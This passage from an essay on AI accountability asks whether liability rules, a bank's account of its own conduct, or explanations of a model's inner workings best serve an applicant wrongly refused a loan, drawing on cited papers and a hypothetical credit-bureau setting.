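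In the Microsoft-funded paper *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) object to placing the whole burden on one party, because that makes it liable for things it can't know about or control. They would keep the regulated company primarily responsible but also hold its suppliers to account according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. That is fairer between companies, but it again requires working out who caused what. An applicant would be better off if the bank had to pay compensation before disputing the bureau's share.

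Strict liability also works less well for loan refusals than for crashes. When a car hits someone, the harm is obvious. A refused applicant usually can't tell whether the refusal was wrong, because banks are supposed to refuse people who are unlikely to repay. She needs an explanation, or someone else's test of the system, to find out whether she has grounds for complaint.

How much explanation is needed also depends on the remedy. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Once the bank accepts that it refused the applicant by mistake, it can compensate her without knowing the cause, but it can't correct the pipeline until someone discovers the 30-day setting.

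People who consider explanation a condition of accountability can point to Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct. Chappidi and colleagues treat understanding the system as central to giving an account, and add that different forums may need different information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice similarly reasoned that the right to contest a decision doesn't fully protect people who can't understand the reasons for it.

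But Bovens requires an explanation of the organisation's conduct. Suppose the bank admits that its committee chose the cut-off when the limit was 60 days and that nobody checked whether the bureau had changed the limit. That fully explains the bank's failure without mentioning any of the model's weights. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on an approach to accountability that relies on this wider kind of evidence. Under that approach, relevant information is recorded from the moment an organisation defines the problem it wants an algorithm to solve.

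Accountability therefore includes an account of conduct. An account of the model's inner steps is one way to support accountability, and it is sometimes indispensable. If the bureau's model had learned to treat quarterly pay as irregular work, nobody could find the mistake by reviewing people's conduct alone. Someone would have to examine how the model handled applicants who are paid quarterly.
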